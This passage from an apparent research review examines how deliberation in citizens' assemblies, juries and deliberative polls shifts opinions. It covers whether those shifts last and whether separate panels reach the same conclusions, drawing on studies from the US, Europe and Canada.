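Unlike these studies, *Beyond Polarization* used a record of what participants said to each other. It covered an online event in 2021 in which 617 people from 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions met in 116 small groups to discuss eight proposals on political reform, climate and the economy. The researchers had language models rate 6,232 statements on whether the speaker supported the proposal (from 0 for opposition to 2 for support), how well the speaker justified the point, and whether the idea was new to the discussion.

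Groups moved in the direction of what their members said. If statements in one group were half a unit more supportive than in another, its average opinion rose by about 0.8 points more on a ten-point scale, after adjusting for where each group started. This alone does little to show that reasons changed minds, because conformity would have the same effect. The same pattern would also appear if members had already changed their minds while reading the briefing and then said so in the group.

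Better justification strengthened the link between what people said and how the group's opinions moved, though it didn't shift opinions in either direction on its own. In a group with average justification, each unit of support went with a shift of 1.60 points. Where justification was one point higher on its five-point scale, the shift was about 2.07 points. People who conform only to the number of voices on each side shouldn't care how good the reasons are, so this is some evidence that reasons matter.

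The pattern also held among people who said nothing about a proposal, who made up 28 percent of each group on average. Each unit of support was associated with a 1.19-point shift in their opinions, and justification strengthened this link at least as much as it did among all participants. This makes it less likely that the statements only reported speakers' earlier changes of mind, although silent members had read the same briefing as the speakers, which could also have shifted their opinions.

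The measure of "justification" is narrower than the word suggests, because the model rated whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". A moving story about a cousin's medical bills would score well, while a sound argument without an example might not. Vivid stories can persuade people for bad reasons as well as good ones. Novelty had no detectable effect, but the margin of error is wide enough that it could matter almost as much as justification, so the result is only weak evidence that people weren't learning much from each other. The researchers didn't vary either feature experimentally, and there was no control group.

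The researchers had control groups for two other online polls, both held with Meta, but couldn't match the transcripts to the survey questions. They instead asked whether deliberation changed who agreed with whom. If everyone drifts toward the average at the same rate, a participant who started out more favorable to a proposal than another will still be more favorable afterward. But if people reconsider the issue for themselves, some participants will switch order.

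In the 2022 poll, which had more than 6,000 participants in 32 countries, about 62 percent of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with 65 percent in the control group. In 2023 the figures were 66 and 69 percent. The differences were small but appeared on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023.

*Beyond Polarization* treats this reshuffling as a sign that participants reconsidered their views. The reshuffling is evidence against a uniform drift toward the middle of the whole sample, but conformity within small groups could also produce it. Suppose Ana starts at 6 in a skeptical group and Ben starts at 5 in an enthusiastic one. If each goes along with the group, Ana may finish at 4 and Ben at 7, reversing their order without either having heard a good reason.

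Changes in disagreement are harder to explain by conformity. In the 2022 poll, opinions became more spread out on 28 of the 71 questions after deliberation, compared with two in the control group. People under strong pressure to agree shouldn't end up disagreeing more. In 2023, however, opinions became more spread out on only four of 44 questions, and they typically converged more among participants than among controls. Deliberation evidently has no single effect on disagreement. This fits a review of 80 papers, cited in *Beyond Polarization*, in which about half the papers reported that deliberation increased polarization and half that it reduced it.

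### Which design features prevent polarization?

Mixing people with different views is the best-supported safeguard. The random seating at AmericaSpeaks shows that tablemates affect the opinions a person ends up with, and the Colorado groups show what can happen when everyone leans the same way. But mixing doesn't protect completely. Esterling and colleagues found hints that liberals at the most divided tables moved further left, although the effect could be due to chance. And if nearly everyone in a country shares an assumption, a randomly chosen group will probably share it too, and nobody in the room will argue against it.

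Balanced briefings and opposing experts are meant to give participants arguments from both sides. Sunstein argues that groups polarize partly because their members draw on a limited pool of arguments, which gives a clear reason to expect this to work, and he credited such materials for the absence of polarization in Fishkin's groups. But deliberative polls combine briefings with mixed groups and moderators, so their results can't show how much the briefings contribute.

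The evidence for moderators and ground rules is weaker still. The natural test is to give like-minded groups the rest of the deliberative treatment and see whether they still polarize. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä published a Finnish experiment on like-minded groups in 2015, but later papers interpret it differently, so it is weak evidence either way. Esterling and colleagues cite it as evidence that well-designed deliberation can protect groups from polarizing, and Luskin and colleagues say its results broadly resemble their own. *Beyond Polarization* lists it among studies suggesting that deliberation can make polarization worse.

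Luskin and colleagues warn about joint decisions and shows of hands. Their warning fits Asch's results, since people find it harder to dissent once everyone else has committed themselves. But they acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on individual design features, so the size of the risk for citizens' assemblies is uncertain.

Private questionnaires at the end are probably the least effective safeguard. They stop people from adjusting their answers to please the group, but in Colorado people had already changed their minds by the time they answered.

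## Do the changes last?

The private questionnaire at the end of a deliberative poll records what people think while the group's influence is still fresh. A later survey can show whether they think the same back home with their usual friends and news sources. An opinion someone adopted only because her group did should fade once she leaves the group, while one she adopted because of good arguments should last at least as long as she remembers them. *Mammography screening*, a paper on a Danish deliberative poll about breast cancer screening, gives another reason to expect considered opinions to last. People who have already heard most of the arguments are less likely to come across a new one that changes their minds.

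But an opinion may last only out of habit or a wish to be consistent. A man who tells a dozen strangers that he has turned against long prison sentences may say the same a year later to avoid contradicting himself. A change that fades may also have been toward the person's reflective opinion. Suppose a woman's support for admitting refugees rises from 0.4 to 0.6 over a weekend, and her full-consideration attitude is 0.7. If months of hostile advertising bring her back to 0.4, she has moved away from her reflective opinion, but a survey would show only that the effect of deliberating had worn off.

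Her return to 0.4 means different things depending on whether she remembers what she learned. The full-consideration attitude assumes full information, so forgetting can't change it. If she has forgotten, her return to 0.4 is only weak evidence against the opinion she held at the end of the weekend. If she remembers, either she has since heard stronger arguments or something other than the information changed her mind that weekend.

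### Policy opinions ten months after Dallas

The most detailed follow-up is of America in One Room, the 2019 event in Dallas where Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals that divided them. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that 491 of the 523 participants answered a follow-up survey in July 2020. The researchers averaged each person's answers on the 26 most divisive proposals into a policy score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The last column of the table is the change that remained in July divided by the change at the end of the weekend.

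| Subject | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later | Share of change remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 29% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 13% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | About 95% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

The three largest changes had mostly disappeared. Overall, a third of the change remained, but deliberation may not have caused any of it, because Fishkin and colleagues found that the long-term effects "appear to wash out" in comparison with the control group. For example, the pandemic may have changed the whole public's views on health care. Participants' feelings about the opposing party had improved in Dallas, but they slipped back too.

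Fishkin and his colleagues blame fading memories, one-sided news and an unusually bitter election campaign. They also argue that the reversal doesn't matter for public consultation, since its purpose is to find out what people think when the issues are fresh and they have just heard the competing arguments. That is reasonable, since a jury's verdict doesn't become worse when the jurors later forget the evidence. But they assume that the opinions at the end of the weekend were the better considered ones, and the same reversal would have happened if participants had merely gone along with their groups. The timing also matters for simulations, because a model trained to reproduce the final questionnaires in Dallas would mostly predict opinions that had faded by the following summer.

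### Voting and political engagement

After July, the researchers asked about the presidential election but did not ask about policy again. In October 2020, 59.5 percent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 percent for Donald Trump, a lead of 28.2 points. In the control group, Biden led by 44.6 to 40.8 percent, or 3.8 points.

The weekend of discussion probably didn't cause that whole difference a year later, which would have been an astonishing effect. Among those who answered in October, participants included about 3 percentage points more Democrats than the control group and 5 points fewer Republicans. If everyone voted for their own party, this would account for about 8 of the 24 points between the two leads. Participants had also started out with somewhat more liberal policy scores. Fishkin and colleagues show that these differences stayed about the same from survey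 to survey, so dropout didn't create the gap in voting intentions. But the groups were unequal from the start.

A further analysis deals with this problem better. The researchers used the control group to estimate how people's characteristics in 2019, including their opinions of Trump and Biden, predicted their votes in 2020. They then applied the same formula to the participants. Its predictions were about right for most participants, but those with policy scores between 3 and 5, slightly left of center, favored Biden more than predicted. The error was largest among those in this range without a college degree. This suggests a real effect on some voters, but a much narrower one than the 28-point lead implies.

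The evidence on turnout is weaker. Fishkin and his colleagues report that 91 percent of participants and 86 percent of the control group intended to vote, but those figures are the percentages who named Biden or Trump. About 7 percent of the control group answered "don't know", compared with 3 percent of participants, so part of the gap may reflect indecision about the candidates. Among people with policy scores in the middle range, participants were 6.4 points more likely than the control group to say they would vote, but the standard error was 4.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

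Changes in political engagement seem to have lasted better than changes in policy opinions. In 2020, participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. This knowledge had not improved by the end of the weekend, so they must have picked it up later.

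Fishkin and colleagues call this a "civic awakening". They argue that deliberating made people more interested in politics and more confident, so they paid attention to the campaign and were more likely to vote, and to vote in line with their policy views. To test this, they estimated how much attending raised the intention to vote through each kind of engagement. The increase was about 2.5 percentage points through following the campaign, 1.2 through confidence in one's opinions and 0.9 through knowledge. None of these had a clear effect on the intention to vote for Biden, but the leftward change in policy scores during the weekend raised it by 1.8 points overall and by about 5 points in the middle range.

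These effects are small, so the civic awakening explains only a little of the 15-point difference in Biden's share of the two groups. The estimates also assume that nothing unmeasured made people both more engaged and more likely to vote. People willing to spend a long weekend talking about politics may already have been unusually engaged. The researchers reply that the two groups started with similar scores on five of seven questions about general political knowledge, and had similar opinions of people who disagreed with them. This makes a large initial difference in engagement less likely, but neither measure shows how closely either group followed politics.

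It is also odd that the change in policy scores affected votes in October, when most of that change had disappeared by July. Perhaps some people switched candidates soon after Dallas and stuck with their choice, since a candidate is easier to remember than positions on 26 proposals. In any case, lasting engagement is weak evidence that opinions became more reflective, because someone can follow a campaign closely and still return to the opinions she had before she deliberated.

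### Follow-ups in Hungary, Denmark and across the European Union

Three European polls asked participants about their policy opinions again two to fourteen months later. In June 2008, 108 people from the Kaposvár district of Hungary spent a weekend discussing unemployment, the economy and the European Union. Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer (2015) surveyed 90 of them and 96 controls again in August 2009, and compare the two groups in *Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event*. In Denmark's poll on the euro, all but nine of the 364 participants answered again after about three months (Andersen and Hansen 2002, *Deliberativt demokrati og den nationale folkehøring om euroen*). EuroPolis surveyed its 348 participants again in August 2009, more than two months after they met.

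| Opinion | Before | End of event | Follow-up | Share of change remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kaposvár, 14 months** | | | | |
| Government must provide jobs for all | 38% | 17% | 43% | None |
| Benefits should go to everyone in need | 53% | 80% | 59% | 22% |
| Share of taxes the EU should distribute | 10% | 23% | 19% | 69% |
| **Denmark, 3 months (0–100)** | | | | |
| The euro would harm the welfare state | 35 | 43 | 39 | 50% |
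| The euro would help Danish business | 72 | 74 | 69 | None |
| **EuroPolis, over 2 months (0–10)** | | | | |
| Immigration is a serious problem | 5.35 | 6.57 | 5.97 | 51% |
| Combat climate change even if it hurts the economy | 5.87 | 6.65 | 6.32 | 58% |
| Climate change is a serious problem | 7.53 | 8.31 | 8.26 | 94% |
| Favorable to immigration | 5.47 | 5.64 | 5.79 | All, and still rising |

At least half of the change usually remained after two or three months, but most of it had usually gone after ten months or more. The change may fade gradually, or the results may differ because the polls differed in subject, country and what happened afterward. None of the polls measured the same people's policy opinions at both intervals, the obvious way to find out how quickly opinions revert.

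The rows for Kaposvár are examples from 20 questions. Lengyel and colleagues found that about half of the answers changed significantly by the end of the weekend. The change was temporary on six questions and lasted on three. The control group had changed in the same way on two of those three, so only the change on EU taxes could be attributed to the poll. The researchers credit the poll with one other lasting effect, on support for an open market. The control group became less favorable to open markets over the year, while participants ended up about where they had started. Deliberation may have made participants harder to sway during the financial crisis, as one would expect from the argument in *Mammography screening*.

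Two lasting effects out of 20 is about what the researchers could expect by chance if the poll had no lasting effect, because they counted any result that chance would produce less than one time in ten. The result on EU taxes is stronger, because chance would produce it less than one time in a hundred. But participants had started significantly below the control group on this question, at 10 percent compared with 15, so regression to the mean may explain part of the rise.

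Over the whole period, participants' individual answers moved no further than the control group's. By the study's figures, the average person in either group ended up roughly 0.3 from where they began on a 0-to-1 scale. That is more than the typical gross change during a deliberative poll, even though half of these people had not deliberated. News from the crisis and the random answering that Converse described must each explain some of the change.

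Danish participants also kept changing their opinions after the event. Andersen and Hansen found that 53 percent changed their answer about the welfare state during the weekend, and 58 percent changed it over the next three months. Ten percent switched sides during the weekend, and 13 percent did afterward. Deliberating evidently didn't settle the question for them. But Denmark held its referendum on the euro during those three months, which gave them plenty of new reasons to reconsider, and the researchers did not survey a control group when they questioned participants again.

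In both Denmark and Kaposvár, people kept much of what they had learned while their opinions drifted back, which makes the reversals harder to explain as forgetting. According to Involve, the Danish participants still had their gains in knowledge after three months, and they had learned arguments against their own position as well as for it. In Kaposvár, participants still knew more about employment rules and local industry than before the poll, although the control group had become better informed about other facts. People may have changed their minds again because they heard new arguments, or because they were no longer with the people they had deliberated with. A quiz is also a limited test of memory, since someone can remember the rules on unemployment benefits but forget why they had seemed unfair.

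Group commitment is a particular problem in citizens' juries, which reach a joint verdict. The Irish Examiner's *Citizens' jury brings in its verdict* reports that Michael Laver and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin asked 56 randomly selected Dubliners to consider waste incineration, and that the jurors rejected it. French and Laver described the jury's opinion shifts as durable in a later academic study. But jurors who have publicly agreed on a verdict have a reason to stand by it that participants in a deliberative poll, who answer private questionnaires, don't have. Durable shifts in a jury are therefore weaker evidence that people changed their minds for good reasons.

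### How much the follow-ups can tell us

Organizers have held dozens of deliberative polls but have rarely followed up with the participants. Lengyel and colleagues named only three earlier follow-ups when they wrote about Kaposvár, including the one for the Danish poll. Of the two longest follow-ups here, one took place during a financial crisis and the other during a pandemic and a presidential campaign, so opinions might last longer in quieter times.

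Dropout among participants is a fairly small concern, since about 98 percent answered again in Denmark, 94 percent in the July survey after Dallas and 83 percent in Kaposvár. Dropout among control groups is a bigger concern. It was heavy in EuroPolis, which could make the participants' changes look more lasting than they were.

The people who attend are less typical than the high response rates suggest. In Kaposvár, 435 people said they were willing to come, but only 108 did. Of the participants who answered every survey, 74 percent were 45 or older, compared with 63 percent of the original sample. The researchers partly dealt with this by drawing their control group from people who were interested in the event but didn't attend. This group is probably a better match for the participants than a random sample of the public, and the comparison with it showed the least sign of a lasting effect.

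## Would a second panel reach the same conclusion?

Follow-up surveys show whether the same people still hold the opinions they formed while deliberating. A stricter test is to have new people deliberate on the same question. If a public has a single reflective view and deliberation leads people to it, separate panels drawn from that public should reach the same conclusion. Deliberation can change people's opinions a lot, and for years, even if the result depended on who happened to speak first. In that case, a second panel would probably reach a different conclusion. Repeated disagreement between panels would suggest what Yudkowsky called spread.

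Panels can also disagree for reasons other than spread. Chance affects who gets selected. Organizers may write different briefings, choose different experts or word the question differently. Panels from different places may face different facts or hold different values, in which case they ought to disagree even after full consideration.

The ideal experiment would draw several random samples from one population and ask them all the same question, with an independent team preparing each sample's briefing and choosing its experts. The available comparisons all fall short of this in different ways.

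| Panels | Population | Briefing and experts | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-data juries, Manchester | Same | Same | Nearly the same |
| First three Texas energy polls | Neighboring regions | Same organizers, some different experts | Nearly the same |
| Electoral reform assemblies | Different | Different | Similar |
| Assisted dying panels | Different | Different | Different |

### How far apart would chance put two panels?

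Suppose half of a population would support a proposal after deliberating, and organizers draw two random panels of n people each. In 95 percent of cases, the gap between the two panels' levels of support will be smaller than

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n)

With 100 people in each panel, this comes to 0.139, or about 14 percentage points. The table's last column gives the equivalent for average ratings on a 0-to-1 scale, assuming a standard deviation of 0.25.

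| Members in each panel | Average gap in support | Gap exceeded 1 time in 20 | Same, for average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 14 points | 34 points | 0.17 |
| 100 | 6 points | 14 points | 0.07 |
| 200 | 4 points | 10 points | 0.05 |

These gaps matter most when opinion is closely divided. If 55 percent of the public would support a proposal after deliberating, two panels of 100 would give opposite majorities about a quarter of the time, and two panels of 200 would do so about one time in seven.

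The true margins are wider, because people who heard the same conversation tend to end up with similar opinions. Suppose differences between groups of 15 account for 5 percent of the variation in final opinions. The variance of a panel's result then grows by a factor of 1 + (14 × 0.05), or 1.7. A panel of 200 is only as informative as 118 independent people, and the 10-point margin becomes 13. The problem is worse for a citizens' jury, because all its members sit through one conversation and we can't tell from their votes how much the result would vary from one conversation to another.

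### Two juries in Manchester

In January 2016, two citizens' juries in Manchester considered how far patients should control access to their medical records. The researchers chose 17 members for each jury from 355 eligible applicants to reflect the country's demographics. The Health eResearch Centre (2016), which helped fund the project, reports that the second jury met a week after the first and followed the same three-day process. The second jury was meant to validate the first one's conclusions, which makes this one of the few deliberate attempts at replication.

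Both juries supported letting a health service body create and share patient records as long as patients could opt out, but the second jury did so by a smaller majority. The *Jury 1 report* records 16 votes for opt-out and one for opt-in, under which the body would need each patient's agreement first. The *Jury 2 report* records ten votes for opt-out and five for opt-in, with one juror wanting the body only to publish its plans and one opposed altogether.

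The two juries chose between different options, so their votes are not strictly comparable. Even if they were, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one between 16 to 1 and 10 to 5 about 8 percent of the time. The Health eResearch Centre's description of the conclusions as "similar (but not the same)" is fair, but with juries this small, only a very large difference could rule out chance.

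The design also makes agreement more likely, because both juries went through the same program and any bias in it would have pushed them toward the same side. A later pair of juries on health data went further, with the same witnesses and facilitators and with jurors selected partly for their views on privacy. This is a good way to test whether different jurors respond alike to the same evidence, but it can't show whether they would reach the same conclusion after hearing different evidence.

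### Eight polls on electricity in Texas

The Texas polls were larger, and their experts varied from poll to poll. Between 1996 and 1998, eight electric utilities each held a deliberative poll of their customers on how to meet future demand for power. *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999) treats the series as a set of replications. Each poll had between 170 and 232 participants. Of the 231 experts who took part, 141 appeared in only one poll.

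The first three polls, in Corpus Christi, Abilene and Shreveport, asked nearly the same questions. On about 20 questions, opinion changed significantly in at least two of the polls, and never in opposite directions. Participants became keener on energy efficiency, buying power from elsewhere and building fossil fuel plants, and they put less weight on using the cheapest fuel. Luskin, Fishkin and Plane call the resemblances "striking", and they are right about the direction of change.

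The final opinions were less alike. Participants ranked four options. The table shows each option's average score before and after deliberation, with 4 as the highest priority.

| Option | Corpus Christi | Abilene | Shreveport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build renewable energy plants | 2.57 to 2.43 | 2.66 to 2.85 | 2.60 to 2.64 |
| Reduce demand through efficiency | 1.89 to 2.90 | 1.86 to 2.60 | 1.97 to 3.10 |
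| Build a fossil fuel plant | 1.81 to 2.60 | 1.69 to 2.12 | 1.67 to 2.06 |
| Buy power from elsewhere | 1.53 to 1.67 | 1.50 to 2.27 | 1.33 to 1.89 |

Before deliberating, all three samples ranked the options in the same order: renewables, efficiency, fossil fuels, purchased power. Afterward, no two samples ranked them the same way. Corpus Christi put fossil fuels second and renewables third, while Abilene put renewables first and fossil fuels last.

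The three polls also differed more after deliberation on policy attitudes in general. Luskin, Fishkin and Plane combined related questions into 11 indices, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Before deliberation, the average gap between the highest and lowest polls was about 0.03, roughly what chance would produce if all three samples came from a single population. Afterward, it was about 0.08, and the gap had widened on nine of the 11 indices. Support for buying electricity, for example, started at 0.30 in every poll and ended at 0.37, 0.55 and 0.44.

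So the samples moved in the same direction but ended up further apart. Deliberation may have caused this by teaching people about local conditions. Customers who know little about electricity may give similar answers everywhere, then diverge sensibly when they learn what their own region can generate or buy. The area around Abilene, for instance, already had some renewable energy and the potential for much more. But the divergence could also have come from differences in what the experts said or how the discussions went. A second poll in any of the three places would have helped separate these explanations, but each utility held only one.

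The differences across the whole series were even larger. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) reports that efficiency gained first-choice support in every poll. But the share of participants who wanted their utility to pursue renewables first ranged from 16 percent in Corpus Christi to 58 percent in Houston, a gap more than four times the usual margin for panels of this size.

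Question wording may explain part of that gap, because the polls did not all ask the same question. The Houston poll asked participants to assume that all the options cost the same, which removes an important objection to renewables. The El Paso poll did too, but it offered three options instead of four. *Consumer Opinions from Other Parts of the Nation*, a review of energy surveys, reports that 42 percent in El Paso chose renewables first and 44 percent chose efficiency. In Houston, only 20 percent chose efficiency.

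### The influence of briefings and experts

Lehr and colleagues found that the general pattern of responses in Texas stayed the same when the speakers changed, which suggests that a few charismatic experts were not responsible for the changes in opinion. We can conclude less about the effect of the choice of arguments, because the organizers recruited experts from the same kinds of interest groups each time.

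The first three polls also had a lot in common, since all three utilities belonged to one company, Central and South West. In *Educated Opinions*, Jones (1997), who worked for the company, describes how environmental groups, consumer advocates and potential competitors reviewed the briefing materials, which the organizers rewrote several times until everyone agreed they were fair. That process guards against an obvious slant, but a document that all sides consider balanced can still leave out something that would have mattered to participants.

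For example, participants in all three polls became less favorable to deregulation, which would let electricity companies compete. In Shreveport, support fell from 0.58 to 0.38. These polls are weak evidence that informed Texans oppose deregulation, because the briefings, discussions and expert panels had hardly mentioned it. It was not yet a major political issue. Luskin, Fishkin and Plane report that the other five polls covered it directly, and that support then rose in some and fell in others, mostly by amounts that could be chance. The three panels apparently agreed because none of them had heard the debate over deregulation.

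The people who ran the polls also wrote most of the assessments. Fishkin developed the method, and he and Luskin helped supervise the research for the first three polls. Guild, Thomas and Lehr co-wrote *Listening to Customers*. Guild was the research psychologist for the first three events, Thomas had suggested the method to the company, and Lehr had moderated the large-group discussions. Their figures are useful, but a separate poll run by an independent team in the same region would have been a better check.

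Panels can also share a bias in who attends. Only about 8 percent of the people the Texas organizers tried to reach attended. Participants differed from other interviewees on only 6 percent of the policy questions, so the bias in their initial opinions was probably small. But if people willing to spend a weekend on electricity policy also respond unusually to evidence, every panel will contain such people, and agreement between panels won't reveal the problem.

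### Three assemblies on electoral reform

Citizens' assemblies last much longer than deliberative polls, so their members have a better chance of getting close to a reflective view. Between 2004 and 2007, assemblies in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands each spent months studying electoral systems, and each recommended a different one.

British Columbia's 161 members chose the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates in districts that elect several representatives. Ontario's 104 members chose a mixed member proportional system, in which people vote for a local representative and a party, and extra seats bring each party's total closer to its share of the vote. The Dutch assembly wanted to keep the country's party-list system with some changes, such as letting people vote for a list as a whole.

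All three assemblies favored some form of proportional representation. The two Canadian assemblies rejected their provinces' existing system, first-past-the-post, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins. As in Texas, the assemblies agreed more on the general direction than on the specific choice.

Chance in selecting members can't easily explain why the Canadian assemblies disagreed. British Columbia's final vote was 146 to 7, according to the ACE Project, an online resource on elections. If that vote were simply a random sample of what the public would think after deliberating, another panel drawn from the same public would almost certainly have reached the same result. Ontario's final votes were also lopsided, but for a different system. Near-unanimity within an assembly is therefore poor evidence that assemblies elsewhere would agree with it. The near-unanimity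 may partly reflect the lectures and discussions its members shared, or the pressure to produce a joint recommendation.

The provinces had different political histories, so their residents' reflective views may really differ. In British Columbia, the party with the most votes had recently lost an election, and the next election left the opposition with two seats. Ontario's recent elections had been less dramatic. Patrick Fournier and colleagues, who studied all three assemblies, concluded that the Canadian ones chose differently because their members valued different objectives.

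In *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies*, Richard French (2012) questions an assumption behind the case for assemblies, that any well-chosen group from the same province would have reached the same conclusion. He asks whether it is plausible that every comparable assembly in British Columbia would have chosen one system and every comparable assembly in Ontario the other. Neither province convened a second assembly, so this was never tested.

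French's main concern is the academic staff. Members arrived knowing almost nothing about electoral systems and learned most of what they needed from a few teachers. At the first meeting in British Columbia, the research director, Kenneth Carty, gave a lecture called "Our Adversarial Political System", which contrasted first-past-the-post with more consensual systems. An observer in one of that day's discussion groups found that members were already sympathetic to less adversarial politics. They may have felt that way before they came, but the lecture could also have shaped what they went on to value.

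Fournier and colleagues found no sign that the staff had pushed members toward a particular system, but they thought it "hard to believe that the experts had no influence at all". Carty and Ontario's academic director, Jonathan Rose, co-wrote the book, which makes this admission more convincing but also means that the finding of no bias is less independent.

Influence over an assembly's values matters more than influence over the technical facts it learns. The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly first settled on three values (local representation, proportionality and voter choice), then designed one version of each electoral system to compare against them. In Ontario, criteria from an all-party committee of legislators shaped how members analyzed the options. Two assemblies could learn the same facts and still choose different systems if one gave more weight to voter choice.

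Public hearings don't seem to have reduced the staff's influence much. Most of the people who spoke to British Columbia's assembly about alternatives preferred the mixed system that its members later rejected. Members felt entitled to discount this because they now knew far more than the speakers did. They may have been right, but their confidence came from the course they had been taught, and a second assembly with different teachers would have tested that course.

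### Assisted dying in Jersey, France and England

A choice between electoral systems depends heavily on technical knowledge, so assisted dying is a better test of whether panels converge on a moral question. Three recent panels on assisted dying reached similar conclusions.

| | Jersey, 2021 | France, 2023 | England, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 23 | 184 | 30, of whom 28 voted |
| Question | Should assisted dying be permitted, and in what circumstances? | Does the framework for end-of-life care suit every situation, or should it change? | Should the law change to permit assisted dying? |
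| In favor of permitting it | 78% | 76% | 71% |

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2024) reports that 20 of the 28 jurors in England agreed with changing the law. AOL's *Citizens' jury in England backs assisted dying for terminally ill* adds that seven disagreed and one was undecided. The French figure comes from Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La convention citoyenne donne son feu vert à l'ouverture du chantier*. A larger share of members, 92 percent, adopted the French convention's final report, which also set out the views of those who opposed assisted dying.

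The three percentages are surprisingly close given how different the panels were, but two of the panels are so small that this is weak evidence that the publics agree. Chance alone could put the Jersey and England panels about 24 points apart, so the two publics might differ much more than the votes did.

It is also unclear how much deliberation contributed to the agreement. If about three-quarters of people in each place already supported assisted dying, three panels would probably return similar majorities even if nobody changed their mind. To show that the panels converged, organizers would also need to compare their opinions at the start. In Texas, where such figures exist, the samples agreed more closely before deliberating than after.

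The panels agreed less on the details. ITV News' *Citizens' Jury votes overwhelmingly in favour of legalising assisted dying in Jersey* (2021) reports that Jersey's jury would allow assisted dying for people with a terminal illness and for people in unbearable suffering, unless a mental condition caused the suffering. A majority supported both assisted suicide, in which patients take the drugs themselves, and euthanasia, in which a doctor administers them. The CESE's *Synthèse de la Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023) reports that 39.9 percent of the French convention's members wanted patients to be able to choose either method, while 28.2 percent wanted euthanasia only as an exception. A clear majority of the convention supported some kind of assisted dying, but no particular version had majority support.

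Care Not Killing (2024), a British group that campaigns against legalizing assisted dying, criticized the project's funder and objected that the Nuffield Council's director had led Compassion in Dying, a charity linked to a campaign for assisted dying. Neither objection shows that the jury heard a slanted case. But three panels that agree would be more persuasive if an organization known to oppose legalization had run one of them.

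Running several panels on the same question in one country would be a clearer test than comparing panels from different countries. In 2015, for example, World Wide Views gave citizens in many countries the same agenda on climate and energy. When national panels disagree, it is hard to tell whether the countries have different reflective views or the panels had different discussions.

### Referendums after assemblies

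British Columbia and Ontario both held referendums on their assemblies' proposals. A referendum may seem like an easier way to check a panel's conclusion, because the whole public can vote.

| Referendum | Proposal | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2005 | Single transferable vote | 57% |
| Ontario, 2007 | Mixed member proportional | 37% |
| British Columbia, 2009 | Single transferable vote | 39% |

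The first vote, in 2005, failed only because the government required 60 percent support across the province, as well as majorities in 60 percent of its districts. By the second vote, in 2009, support for the assembly's proposal had fallen by 18 points. The assembly had deliberated only once, and the evidence its members had heard was the same for both votes. The results must therefore have depended largely on something other than that evidence, so we shouldn't read the first vote as nearly confirming the assembly's conclusion or the second as refuting it.

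Most voters had not studied or discussed the question as the assembly's members had. Lang notes that British Columbians knew little about either the proposal or the assembly in 2005, and the Institute On Governance found that knowledge was low in Ontario and stayed low. Even if these voters reject a proposal, the assembly may have been right about what they would think after deliberating, which is what an assembly, unlike an ordinary poll, is meant to find out.

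Voter approval is also weak evidence that an assembly was right. Voters may support a proposal for their own reasons, and French suggests that memories of two lopsided elections may have increased support in 2005. They may also follow the assembly's advice. Fred Cutler and colleagues found that many supporters in British Columbia had learned little about the new system but trusted the assembly because its members were ordinary people like themselves. These voters were relying on the assembly's judgment, so their votes can't independently confirm it.

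Fournier and colleagues tried to get around the problem by estimating how people would have voted if everyone had been as well informed as the best-informed minority. They found that support for the new system would have been much higher. French objects that people who already disliked the old system may have been more likely to read about a new one, in which case their opinion led to their knowledge rather than the other way around.

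Ireland's referendums are better known because voters there accepted some major proposals. Citizens' panels had recommended allowing same-sex marriage, which 62 percent of voters approved in 2015, and removing the constitutional ban on abortion, which 66 percent approved in 2018. But on the same day as the marriage vote, 73 percent rejected a lower minimum age for presidential candidates, which the panel that recommended same-sex marriage had also supported. Irish voters had debated marriage and abortion for decades and had probably thought very little about the age of presidents. The results may therefore reflect how familiar each issue was more than how well the panels deliberated.

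## Are deliberated opinions more coherent, and do people stand by them?

Two panels may agree only because they heard the same one-sided case, so a successful replication doesn't show that anyone's opinions improved. Neblo argues in *Change for the Better* that the case for deliberation depends on how people change their minds. If they do it by deferring to powerful people or conforming to the group, deliberation wastes money at best and does harm at worst.

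Nobody can compare a new opinion with the one a person would hold after full consideration, but a better opinion should show indirect signs. People should know more, have preferences that fit together better, and still prefer the new opinion when reminded of the old one. Good propaganda could produce some of the same signs, so each sign is evidence of a better opinion only if it would be absent when organizers had simply led people to a conclusion.

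### Factual knowledge

Participants in deliberative polls learn a good deal. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) reports the share of factual questions that participants answered correctly in six polls, one of which covered two issues.

| Subject | Number of questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Shreveport | 5 | 44% | 64% |
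| Electricity, Corpus Christi | 5 | 36% | 58% |
| Electricity, Abilene | 5 | 40% | 69% |
| Sharing taxes, New Haven | 6 | 36% | 61% |
| Airport, New Haven | 6 | 41% | 59% |
| Becoming a republic, Australia | 12 | 52% | 76% |
| The monarchy, Britain | 9 | 65% | 79% |

The average gain was 22 percentage points. Answering the same quiz twice could explain some of it, but probably not much, since the New Haven participants learned little about tax sharing until they had discussed it.

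People who learn more also seem to change their minds more. Farrar and colleagues report that the people who knew most at the end of the earlier British and Australian polls tended to have changed their views the most. In EuroPolis, however, knowledge explained little of participants' attitudes.

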